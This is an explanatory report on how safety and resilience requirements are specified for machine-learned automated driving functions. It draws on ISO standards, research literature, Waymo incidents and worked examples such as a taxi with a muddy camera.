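# Resilience and Safety Requirements for Machine-Learned Driving Functions

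## Learned driving functions and the terms used to specify them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, without a human driver, while switched on and within their operating limits. These systems rely on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers make conventional car software safe largely by writing down what each part must do and checking that it does. For a learned component, even the first step is difficult. This affects both safety requirements, which limit the risk a function may create, and resilience requirements, which set how much of its service must continue during a disruption and how it must recover.

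### From camera image to steering command

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical modular design, in which four modules work in sequence. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car, marks out the drivable area, and estimates where other road users are and how fast they are moving. As the car approaches a pedestrian crossing, for example, perception might turn a camera image into a box labelled "pedestrian", 30 metres ahead, moving towards the kerb at walking pace. Prediction estimates what will happen over the next several seconds, in this case that the person will probably step onto the crossing. Planning then computes a path and speed that bring the car to a stop before the crossing, and control converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. A high-definition map often supplies the fixed geometry of the road, so perception has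 less to work out.

Machine learning entered this chain at the sensing stage. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) described sensing as largely done by neural networks and planning as usually done by more traditional software. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) allowed for learned models in both perception and planning and left control to conventional algorithms.

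The modular design is easy to debug because engineers can inspect what passes between modules and replace them individually. However, an error in one module can cause errors in later ones. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which can lead to a wrong path and then a collision. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that developers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with good planning. For example, a detector can raise its score by getting better at detecting distant parked cars without improving the car's path.

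An end-to-end design trains one network, or a tightly coupled set of networks, to turn sensor data into a path or a control command. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites a network that learns by imitation. It receives a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command, and outputs the driving action directly. Such a network need not explicitly label pedestrians at any stage, so if the car fails to brake for one, engineers cannot easily tell whether the network missed the person or detected the person and still produced a bad path.

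Few current systems are that bare. Some networks also learn side tasks such as object detection and depth estimation, which makes them easier to interpret. The 2026 survey calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term for systems that keep much of their internal structure but train all of it around the final driving behaviour. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task, and Tesla replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end design. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that the modular code had been much easier to debug but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a design between modular and end-to-end. In its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the components pass each other learned embeddings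 (lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training), and the training signal can flow back through the whole chain. Waymo (2026) also describes a vision-language model that supplies hints about unusual scenes. This model is too slow for real-time control, so a faster path built on sensor fusion controls the car from moment to moment.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo competes with companies that build such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Still, the difference between modular and end-to-end systems matters in practice because requirements must apply to something engineers can measure. In a modular system they can set a requirement for the list of detected pedestrians, but in a pure end-to-end system they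 have only the sensor data going in and the path coming out. Side tasks provide some of the missing intermediate outputs, though a correct bounding box from a side task is weaker evidence because the path may not depend on it.

### Levels of automation and the missing driver

The industry sorts driving automation into six levels according to which driving tasks the human and the system each perform. SAE International, an engineers' association, defined the levels, and the International Organization for Standardization repeats the definitions in its standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022).

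| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Human | Human | Human | None set |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
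| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task.

The fallback column matters most for resilience. Fallback is the response to a failure, a detected weakness of the function or behaviour that could become dangerous. The vehicle either continues driving or is brought to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a trip that cannot continue safely. If ice blocks a sensor, for example, the driver of a level 2 vehicle takes over and should already be watching the road. At level 3, a person in the car may be doing something else but must be able to take over within a suitable time. In a level 4 taxi with an empty driver's seat, the system itself must detect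 the blockage and establish whether the remaining sensors are good enough for a degraded mode, a planned way of driving on with reduced capability. If they are not, it must stop somewhere safe.

According to Rueß and Burton, the basic assumptions of traditional safety engineering include a responsible human operator, predictable behaviour and a well-defined operating context. More autonomy removes the operator. They point out that the assumption of a responsible operator already fails for automatic emergency braking, where the car must react faster than any human could. The fallback that a person used to provide therefore becomes a technical function that needs its own requirements.

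### Hazards, goals and requirements

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the designers built the system for. It includes roads, times of day and weather and, under ISO's definition, conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its speed and the state of its sensors. For example, a taxi service's ODD might cover driving on the mapped streets of one city at up to 70 km/h, with no snow and all roof sensors working.

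A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. For example, continuing to drive towards a person is a hazard, but failing to detect that person in one image is not yet one. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that society finds morally unacceptable.

ISO 21448 describes how a hazard can arise without a fault. For example, an emergency braking function on a motorway might mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake hard. The triggering condition is the set of circumstances that led to the mistake. The performance insufficiency is the limit of the function that made the mistake possible, in this case inaccurate perception. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the rest of the scene, such as how closely the next car is following.

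A safety goal is a top-level safety requirement that answers a hazard. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe how engineers refine such goals into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements on hardware and software. For the crossing, an invented chain could run as follows:

- Hazard: the car drives into the path of a pedestrian on a crossing.
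- Safety goal: the car must not enter a crossing while a pedestrian is on it or about to step onto it.
- Functional requirement: the car must detect pedestrians at the crossing early enough to stop.
- Software requirement: the detector must report such pedestrians from a stated distance, with a stated accuracy and within a stated time.

Hazard analysis also assigns each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from ASIL A for the lowest risk to ASIL D for the highest. The requirements derived from the goal inherit its level, which determines how rigorous the development and testing must be.

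Verification checks each step of this refinement against the step before it. Validation assesses whether the result is safe enough in use. ISO 21448 describes it as assurance, through examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. One possible target is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. If nobody considered people on kick scooters when writing the requirements, the detector may pass verification in full while the car remains dangerous to them, and only validation might reveal the gap.

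### Why learned components resist specification

In a hypothetical example of an ordinary software requirement, if the measured speed is above 130 km/h, the system must refuse a request to switch on, and do so within 100 milliseconds. Every term has an exact meaning, and the rule covers all possible speeds, including those no one will test. A programmer can implement it with a single comparison, and a tester will try values just below, at and just above the limit.

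Salay and Czarnecki argue that nobody can completely specify a requirement such as "the detector must recognise pedestrians". They cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. Someone pushing a bicycle probably counts, but a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole, a child in a dinosaur costume and a person lying on the road would each need another clause, and the list has no natural end. This difficulty is also why developers turned to machine learning for such tasks. However, the process in ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, assumes complete safety requirements for each component, so that engineers can trace its behaviour back to the hazards.

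Training data cannot replace a specification. A specification applies to every input it covers, potentially an infinite number, while a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative. Training does not verify the model either, since it fits the model to those same examples. The model may learn incidental details of the data. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data may contain very few of them, and real-world conditions can change after release until they no longer match the data.

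Rueß and Burton trace part of the problem to public roads, which they call an open context, meaning an environment that no one can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. This creates a "semantic gap" between the function people intend and the function they manage to specify. The gap comes from the task, so it would remain even if engineers wrote a pedestrian detector by hand. Machine learning adds separate problems, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input and inner workings that people cannot read.

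Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software remain usable under these obstacles, weighting each method by the strength of its recommendation. With no specification but a readable implementation, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the figures are 26% and 97%. The scores do not measure how many faults each method finds. They also do not cover the two obstacles combined, which is the usual situation for a neural network used for perception. Still, the 97% suggests that ordinary testing depends heavily on having a specification, which is a good reason to write even a partial one.

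Kuwajima and colleagues, writing from the car-parts supplier DENSO and the Tokyo Institute of Technology, show what a partial specification could look like. They propose to treat the test data as the requirement and the training data as part of the design. Developers commonly split one pool of data into a training part and a test part, so the two resemble each other while their relation to the road stays unknown. Under the proposal, engineers first specify the conditions the car will meet and in what proportions, then collect test data to match, and set a required performance for each condition. Their example, with figures chosen only for illustration, concerns a classifier that tells pedestrians from vehicles:

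| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

This is the learned counterpart of the speed rule. It allows errors but limits their rate, and it is meaningless without the data on which engineers measure that rate. It is also incomplete because the example has no entry for a pedestrian the system fails to detect at all.

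The table has separate rows because errors cluster in particular conditions. If pedestrians appear in the same proportions as in the test data, the table's requirements average out at 88% of pedestrians classified correctly. A model that reaches 95% on fine days, 92% on both fine nights and rainy days, and 40% on rainy nights would have the same average. It would meet a requirement on the average alone, but pedestrians would be at greater risk on rainy nights.

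Errors also cluster in time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 1 in 100,000. But successive images show the same person in the same dark coat against the same headlights, so whatever caused the first miss is still present in the fifth image. In the worst case, the detector misses one pedestrian in ten in every image of that person.

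Because a learned component's behaviour comes from the data, the program code alone does not identify it. The same code can produce a different model if the training set or random starting point changes. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore want developers to record the model structure, training data and training settings, including the random seeds, so that others can reproduce the training.

### Four ISO documents

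Four documents divide up this ground, and all of them are under revision as of December 2026.

**ISO 26262**, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed camera circuit or a software bug. The 2018 edition is in force, and the comment period on a working draft of the next edition's vocabulary part closed on 3 March 2026.

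**ISO 21448**, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with systems that work as built but are still dangerous because of gaps in the specification or limits of the technology. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not cyberattacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. The first edition, published in June 2022, remains current, and a new working draft has been under study since 3 July 2026.

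**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI inside the vehicle, mainly machine learning. It addresses wrong or inadequate outputs of AI elements, along with their systematic and hardware errors, and describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. In February 2026, ISO marked this first edition for revision, and on 7 October it registered a multi-part successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

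**ISO/TS 5083**, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole automated driving system at levels 3 and 4. It gives guidance on design, verification, validation and the period after deployment. It replaced a 2020 technical report, ISO/TR 4804, and ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publishing it.

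## How resilience requirements differ from safety requirements

The goal of all four ISO documents is the absence of unreasonable risk. This goal limits harm, but it does not specify how much driving the system must still deliver. A taxi that stays in its depot all day creates almost no risk on the road, but it carries no passengers. A resilience requirement specifies the minimum service that must remain when something goes wrong and how soon the rest must return.

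### Definitions of resilience

Jean-Claude Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* defines resilience as the "persistence of dependability when facing changes". A dependable system delivers service that people can justifiably trust. Dependability includes availability, reliability, safety, confidentiality, integrity and maintainability, so a resilient system must remain safe when facing changes. A taxi that kept to its schedule in a snowstorm by driving dangerously would not be resilient in this sense.

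Laprie's "changes" can affect the system's functions, its environment or its technology. They can happen over seconds or years, and some cannot be foreseen. Mud on a camera is a foreseeable change that takes effect at once. A new kind of electric scooter may spread through a city over several years, until the detector's training data no longer match the traffic on the street.

The British-Japanese research project TIGARS defined resilience for the service instead of the computer. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) defines it as a service's ability to adapt to internal and external changes so that its functions can be "continued as much as possible or be recovered as fast as possible". *Resilience* (Laprie, 2007) had described a system's service as its behaviour as its users perceive it. For the passenger of a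 stopped taxi, the service has failed even if every safety mechanism in the car worked. The project therefore advises engineers to write resilience requirements for the whole service before dividing them among vehicles, roadside sensors and cloud systems.

For *Resilience-By-Design*, Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu (2025) found 70 entries for "resilience" on ISO's online vocabulary platform and selected nine relevant definitions. These definitions all included resistance to faults and outside disruptions, a controlled transition to limited operation, and recovery. *Resilience-By-Design* defines a resilient car system as one that keeps its intended functions working and available "despite unexpected disruptive events", including cyberattacks, changes in the environment, internal failures, communication problems and wrong data.

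This definition is looser than the analysis behind it. It leaves out recovery, and the word "unexpected" would exclude a muddy camera, which designers expect. It also leaves out safety so, read literally, it would apply to a taxi that kept driving blindly after losing a camera. *The story of resilience, Part 1* (2022), from a second Fraunhofer institute, IKS, adds safety by defining resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". The institute's director, Trapp, kept that wording in *Resilience Revisited* (2025). Under this definition, engineers improve the service as much as they can within a fixed safety limit.

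### The resilience graph

The resilience graph plots a system's capability over time, from before a disruption until after it. Mpidi Bita and colleagues divide it into detection, degradation, mitigation and recovery phases.

A taxi is driving at 50 km/h when mud covers its front camera. With the camera, it reliably detects pedestrians up to 60 metres ahead. With its other sensors alone, it manages 15 metres. The taxi needs half a second to react to a pedestrian and then brakes at 5 m/s², so its stopping distance in metres, at a speed of *v* metres per second, is:

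0.5*v* + *v*²/10

The taxi's stopping distance is 26 metres at 50 km/h, 15 metres at 36 km/h and 11 metres at 30 km/h. Because of the mud, the taxi can now stop within its range of sight only at speeds up to 36 km/h, down from about 80 km/h.

Detection time is the time between an event and the system detecting it. If detection takes half a second, the taxi travels another 7 metres at a speed that is no longer safe.

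**Degradation.** In the published graph, capability declines once the system detects the disruption. This is true of the taxi's speed, which the taxi lowers on purpose, but its ability to see pedestrians dropped sharply as soon as the mud landed. Slowing gently from 50 to 36 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 1.9 seconds. Including the detection time, the taxi spends about 2.4 seconds driving too fast for what it can see. How far capability declines depends on the system's robustness. A taxi with a second camera covering the same area would lose less.

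During **mitigation**, the system contains the disruption and stops its capability from declining further. The mitigation time is how long this takes. The taxi discards the muddy images so that they cannot corrupt the other sensors' results, settles at 30 km/h and picks a route without fast roads. Its capability is now low but stable.

**Recovery.** The system tries to regain its original capability, with three possible end states:

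- It stays below the original level. The washer fails to clear the lens, and the taxi drives at 30 km/h until a mechanic can clean it.
- It returns to the original level. The washer works, and the taxi speeds up again.
- It rises above the original level. The developer retrains the detector on images from muddy lenses, so the next splash costs the fleet less.

The washer works within seconds and the retraining takes weeks, so a requirement must state which end state the vehicle must reach and by when. It must also state which capability is being measured. A graph of the taxi's actual speed would stay flat during the detection time, when the danger is greatest, while a graph of the highest safe speed would already show the drop. Mpidi Bita and colleagues leave open how to use the graph to compare vehicles quantitatively, and choosing the capability is a large part of that problem.

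### Robustness and fault tolerance

Robustness is the ability to keep performance within bounds under known, limited variation without changing mode. In light rain, a robust pedestrian detector loses a few metres of range and the taxi drives on as before. Fraunhofer IKS uses the term "resilience" only for changes that a system cannot handle by doing the same thing more rigorously. Its example is an ant colony in a new habitat, which survives by adopting new structures and behaviour. The taxi with the muddy camera also has to change its behaviour, because the detector cannot recover an image that the mud has blocked.

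*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) draws nested regions around a learned component. In the innermost region, the component delivers its expected service under normal conditions. The region of robustness extends this to a wider range of inputs. In the region of resilience, the component fails, but other parts of the system, such as a runtime monitor that orders a lower speed, prevent the whole system from failing. Beyond that region, the system fails too. Engineers can therefore require robustness of the component itself, but resilience only of the system around it.

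The distinction is less clear for other designs. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, cites a document on power grids according to which burying cables against hurricanes may not count as resilience, but installing spare cables does. Although customers may notice no difference, burying cables protects them from the storm, while spare cables keep the grid running after the storm has destroyed others.

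Fault tolerance is the ability to keep operating after a fault or error has occurred. It usually targets specific faults that engineers have already identified, according to Mpidi Bita and colleagues, whereas a resilient system must also handle events that nobody can fully predict. Many disruptions are not faults of the vehicle. When police close a lane, for example, all its sensors and computers may be working perfectly. Laprie therefore described resilience as a generalisation of fault tolerance to "change tolerance".

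The sources disagree about whether resilience covers failures inside the system. Fraunhofer IKS assigns these to reliability and limits resilience to changes in the context, while TIGARS and Mpidi Bita and colleagues include both. The wider definition is more practical for requirements because a passenger waits just as long whether a circuit failed or a street flooded.

### Disruptions within and beyond the design basis

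Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types of resilience by what the designers undertook to handle. Type 1 is resilience to design-basis disruptions, and engineers can express it in familiar terms such as fault tolerance and availability. Type 2 is resilience to everything beyond the design basis, including threats that designers dismissed as incredible or ignored for some other reason, and threats that nobody had thought of. In the project's judgment, engineers often succeed with Type 1, and Type 2 is much harder.

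A Type 1 requirement specifies a particular disruption, such as "If mud covers the front camera". A tester can create that condition, and the requirement can then set a time and a speed for the response. Engineers cannot specify an unknown event in this way, but they can write a requirement for its effects, such as this one (again invented): "If the taxi cannot find a permitted path for 10 seconds, for any reason, it must wait where it does not obstruct emergency vehicles and connect to a human assistant." The trigger is the taxi's inability to proceed, so the requirement applies equally to a parade, a fallen tree and something no one has imagined. A Type 2 requirement like this can only demand a general capability. TIGARS made the same distinction when it analysed an imaginary delivery service, with specific responses for expected faults and a default response for the rest.

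According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's taxis, which are spreading to 15 US cities and more, keep encountering situations they have no script for. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes one from 6 November 2026. The California Highway Patrol was holding back freeway traffic while officers cleared debris. A Waymo taxi edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the taxi eventually returned to the stopped lane.

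Police routinely use such "traffic breaks", so this one was at least foreseeable. Whether an event is Type 1 or Type 2 depends on whether the designers set out to handle it, which may have little to do with how strange it is. An event's type can also change. Two weeks later, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo was issuing a recall, by software update, over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. From then on, these situations belong to the design basis.

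In the meantime, California had banned the taxis from its freeways, and Waymo had suspended interstate driving nationwide. The fleet continued on local roads and minor state highways. The suspension was in effect a degraded mode for the whole service. The ability to impose such a mode quickly is a Type 2 capability because it works whatever the cause. This ability also depends on people. Strigini describes resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies organisations such as hospitals and railways and stresses people's ability to respond to events that no procedure covers. A driverless taxi lacks the person best placed to do this, so the operator has to provide the ability through remote assistants and roadside crews.

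General capabilities are hard to assess. Strigini notes that engineers may be able to predict how often a well-known hardware failure will occur, but know only vaguely how often software will fail in a highly reliable system. Even in the second case, they can often work out which of two designs will cope better. But they have no indication of how well they have prepared for surprises that violate the assumptions of their models. A tester can confront the taxi with a parade and a fallen tree, but success in those tests is little evidence of how it will handle the next surprise.

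Broad defences can also introduce new failures. In the 1970s, engineers began to run the same computation on several separate computers so that a working majority could outvote a faulty one. They discovered that a faulty computer could send different messages to each of the others and so prevent the majority from enforcing the correct result. Tolerating one faulty computer could take four machines rather than the three designers had expected.

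Even so, regulators already ask for something close to Type 2 evidence. According to Mpidi Bita and colleagues, a manufacturer seeking German type approval for an autonomous vehicle must show that the vehicle can safely handle environmental conditions that may occur within its operating range but cannot be reproduced in tests.

### One camera failure, two requirements

The muddy camera is a design-basis disruption, so engineers can give numbers for it. In the invented case, the two requirements might read:

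- **Safety requirement:** From 2.5 seconds after the loss of the front camera, the taxi must not exceed the speed from which it can stop within the range of its working sensors.
- **Resilience requirement:** After the loss of the front camera, the taxi must detect the loss within 0.5 seconds and continue at 30 km/h wherever the safety requirement allows. It must return to normal speed within 2 minutes, or the operator must provide the passenger with another vehicle within 20 minutes.

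If the taxi stopped in its lane and never moved again, it would fail the resilience requirement but could still meet the safety requirement, unless engineers added a requirement about where it may stop. The resilience requirement applies only "wherever the safety requirement allows", so the taxi must not keep driving normally when that would be unsafe. For example, if fog reduced the remaining sensors' range to 8 metres, the taxi would have to slow from 30 km/h, at which it needs 11 metres to stop, to about 24 km/h.

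| | Safety requirement | Resilience requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | Risk of hitting someone | Loss of service and length of the interruption |
| Over what time | Until the speed is safe again (2.5 seconds), and from then on | Until the service is back (up to 20 minutes) |
| At what level | Vehicle, then its components | Service, then vehicles, depots and staff |
| With what evidence | Hazard analysis, and tests showing that dangerous behaviour is rare enough | Tests that cause the disruption and time each phase, and records of real recoveries |

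Both kinds of requirement contain time limits, but the limits apply to different things. Trapp gives a typical safety goal for a cruise control system: it must avoid unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² for more than one second. The goal has the integrity level ASIL C because people at a pedestrian crossing could be harmed. The one-second limit applies to how long the dangerous behaviour may last, so a car that cuts the unwanted acceleration in time meets the goal even if the cruise control never works again.

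Safety also has a more mature method, in which the ASIL sets how rigorous the work must be. The car industry has no equivalent scale for resilience, and Mpidi Bita and colleagues say that the content of a resilience concept still needs to be established. For now, a figure such as the 20 minutes above comes from what the operator wants to promise its passengers or what a city requires in its permit.

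### Stopping and continuing

Strigini notes that making a system safer can reduce its availability, the share of time in which it delivers its service. Redundant computers are a simple example. As Delseny and colleagues explain, a system with two channels can detect an error when they disagree and switch to a safe state, but it generally cannot identify which channel is wrong. A system with three channels may be able to exclude the faulty one and keep operating. If the safe state really is safe, the third channel improves only availability.

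A car's usual safe state is a stop. TIGARS considers a vehicle that suffers a critical failure and pulls over onto the shoulder. This usually achieves vehicle-level safety, but the passenger is stranded and may be standing beside fast traffic. The operator still has to arrange other transport, recover the vehicle to shorten the time at risk, and tell everyone involved where the vehicle is so they can avoid a second accident.

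A stop in a live lane may fail both resilience and safety requirements, because it ends the trip and puts a stationary obstacle in front of other drivers. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two Waymo taxis that stood at an intersection for 50 minutes, until a woman stuck behind them called the police. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, taxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. These individual incidents don't show how often such stops happen, but the dead batteries show why a requirement on each vehicle is not enough. A tow truck can remove one taxi with an empty battery, but the same traffic jam drained several at once and also obstructed towing.

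Driving on is sometimes safer than stopping. Suppose the muddy taxi can either stop in its lane or drive 400 metres to a lay-by at 30 km/h, which takes 48 seconds. If a stop in the lane would last 50 minutes, as at that intersection, driving on creates less total risk unless each second of it is more than about 60 times as dangerous as each second of standing still. The actual ratio depends on the road, since stopping on a fast, unlit road is much more dangerous than stopping in a quiet street. If the operator can remove a stopped taxi in five minutes, the threshold falls from 60 to about 6. Faster recovery can therefore change which manoeuvre is safer, so engineers cannot settle the safety requirement for stopping without knowing how quickly a stopped taxi will be recovered.

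At the police line on the freeway, by contrast, the taxi was right to wait, and a requirement to keep moving whenever possible would have made its behaviour worse. Trapp proposes to keep the two aims in separate parts of the system. One part handles only safety and can intervene as a last line of defence, while the other tries to provide a good service without triggering an intervention. The safety part therefore takes priority, but it still needs a sound estimate of the danger of stopping.

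### Is resilience only a new name?

A sceptic can object that all of this is existing work under a fashionable label. Delseny and colleagues, who come mostly from the aerospace, rail and car industries, use "resilience" as a synonym for fault tolerance, although they mention the broader definition. Laprie observed that computing specialists had mostly used "resilient" this way for more than 30 years, and said the word had recently spread as a buzzword. Car industry standards already cover faults and attacks, and ISO 21448 adds performance insufficiencies and fallback.

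The objection is right for much of Type 1. Detecting the mud, ignoring the camera and slowing down are ordinary fault tolerance, and a competent safety team would require them anyway. One example that Mpidi Bita and colleagues use against the objection supports it. A Tesla's driver assistance had a potentially fatal blind spot in which the radar did not detect a crossing trailer and the camera did not interpret the trailer's white side as an obstacle. The researchers argue that a resilient system should have recognised the changed conditions and acted. But if no sensor registers anything unusual, the detection phase never begins. The car needed better perception or a check that could expose the error, both of which ISO 21448 covers.

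Their stronger example is from 2015, when Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take over a Jeep's brakes and steering remotely through its infotainment system. A resilient car would detect the attack, isolate the infotainment system until engineers had dealt with the weakness, and then switch it back on. There are good safety and security reasons for the isolation, but switching the system back on does not make anyone safer, so a safety analysis would never require it. The same is true of sending a replacement taxi in the camera example once the first one has stopped in a safe place.

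The reply therefore holds for restoring service and for looking beyond the single vehicle. In 2020, TIGARS found no automotive standard that focused on dependability or safety at the level of the service, and in 2025 Mpidi Bita and colleagues still found none specifically for resilience. The reply is weaker for unknown events. Mpidi Bita's group argues that ISO 21448 can reduce the number of unknown scenarios but never eliminate them, and that a separate resilience concept must cover the rest. The argument is plausible, but the group presents its programme as a hypothesis and leaves a detailed case study for later.

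Strigini warns against valuing recovery for its own sake, using the example of two computers exposed to heavy electromagnetic noise. One has thick shielding and is hardly affected, while the other fails often but always recovers in time to maintain correct service. Both are equally dependable in that environment, although many people would call only the second one resilient. If the second occasionally failed to recover, the shielded one would be the better choice. However, the second computer's recovery mechanism may also help against problems that shielding does not stop. Likewise, a cover that keeps mud off the taxi's camera lens can satisfy the resilience requirement as well as a washer can, but the taxi still needs a slower mode in case the camera's electronics fail.

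## Setting safety targets for the whole vehicle

The safety requirement for the muddy taxi limits its speed after a camera failure, but it does not specify how often the taxi may exceed that limit. No machine stays within a limit every time, so engineers have to decide what rate of dangerous failures is acceptable. They set this rate for the whole vehicle first and then divide it among the vehicle's parts.

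### From a hazard to a safety goal

In ISO 26262, the first step is called hazard analysis and risk assessment. At the pedestrian crossing, the hazard is that the car drives into the path of someone on it. A malfunction could cause this, for example if the perception computer freezes and the planner keeps working from an old picture of an empty road.

The same malfunction does different harm in different places, so engineers combine the hazard with a series of driving situations and rate each combination on three scales:

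- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries the victim may not survive).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in that situation, not how often the computer freezes. At E4, the situation comes up on almost every drive.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the people involved can still prevent the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could do so, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that.

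A table in the standard converts the ratings into an integrity level. For ratings of 1 and above, the result is the same as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. With invented ratings, the frozen computer might come out like this:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | With a driver watching | With no driver |
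|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street at 50 km/h, person on a crossing | S3 | E4 | C2, ASIL C | C3, ASIL D |
| Car park at 10 km/h, person walking ahead | S1 | E4 | C1, QM | C3, ASIL B |
| Motorway at 100 km/h, person on the carriageway | S3 | E1 | C3, ASIL A | C3, ASIL A |

The safety goal of keeping the car off an occupied crossing takes the highest ASIL assigned to any of the situations it covers, which is ASIL C with a driver watching and ASIL D without one.

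Removing the driver raises the safety level most where a driver could best prevent harm. The level for the car park rises by two, while the level for the motorway stays the same because few drivers could have reacted in time anyway. A C3 rating is not quite automatic for an empty car, since the rating also counts what other people can do, and a pedestrian may jump back. But engineers can no longer justify a low level by relying on a driver to brake.

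### Acceptance criteria for performance insufficiencies

An ASIL D rating requires engineers to work rigorously to prevent faults such as the computer freezing, but it does little about a detector that misses a pedestrian while the computer is working correctly. For such performance insufficiencies, engineers working to ISO 21448 need an acceptance criterion, which states the level of risk they will tolerate from the function's limitations.

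The criterion can be a number, such as ISO's example of a reasonable accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. It can also be a comparison. If lane-keeping assistance wrongly tugs at the wheel, engineers can compare the tug with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with. This comparison assumes that a driver is holding the wheel, so it does not apply to a driverless taxi.

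Each criterion then needs at least one validation target, a value that testers can measure to argue that the car meets the criterion. A hypothetical criterion is no more than one collision with a pedestrian per 40 million kilometres. One target could be the number of hours driven on roads without a dangerous approach to a crossing, and another could be the share of simulated crossings at which the car stops in time.

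ISO 21448 leaves the choice of number to the manufacturer. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, criticise the standard for giving no guidance on how to set quantitative criteria, particularly for deciding when few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. They add that parties may define tolerable risk differently. An operator, a regulator and a cyclist could accept the method and still disagree about the figure of 40 million.

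### How safe is acceptable?

A fixed rate is the easiest target to divide and check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, suggests in a footnote a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show it leaves no unreasonable risk.

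The unit used for a safety target affects how strict it is for different vehicles. At an average of 30 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death per 300 million kilometres. At 100 km/h it is one per billion, so the same target is more than three times as strict, per kilometre, for a motorway shuttle as for a city taxi. A fixed target also becomes outdated as roads get safer. Britain wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% by 2035, and if it succeeds, a target based on today's accident rate will look lax.

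A target of causing less harm overall than human drivers varies with the traffic. The argument for it is that if an automated fleet kills fewer people than the drivers it replaces, every year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. The EU regulation defines "unreasonable risk" in roughly this way, as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle. The comparison must use comparable services and situations within the ODD. National statistics that include icy country roads would therefore be the wrong baseline for a taxi that stays on dry city streets.

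The average is also a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A stricter target is to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. According to the UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, British law already judges human drivers by this standard. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes it for automated vehicles too. It reports that some respondents called the standard unambitious for machines that never tire. Others answered that a higher standard would delay deployment and its benefits, and industry respondents said nobody had defined a measurable one. When an earlier government proposed the careful-driver standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

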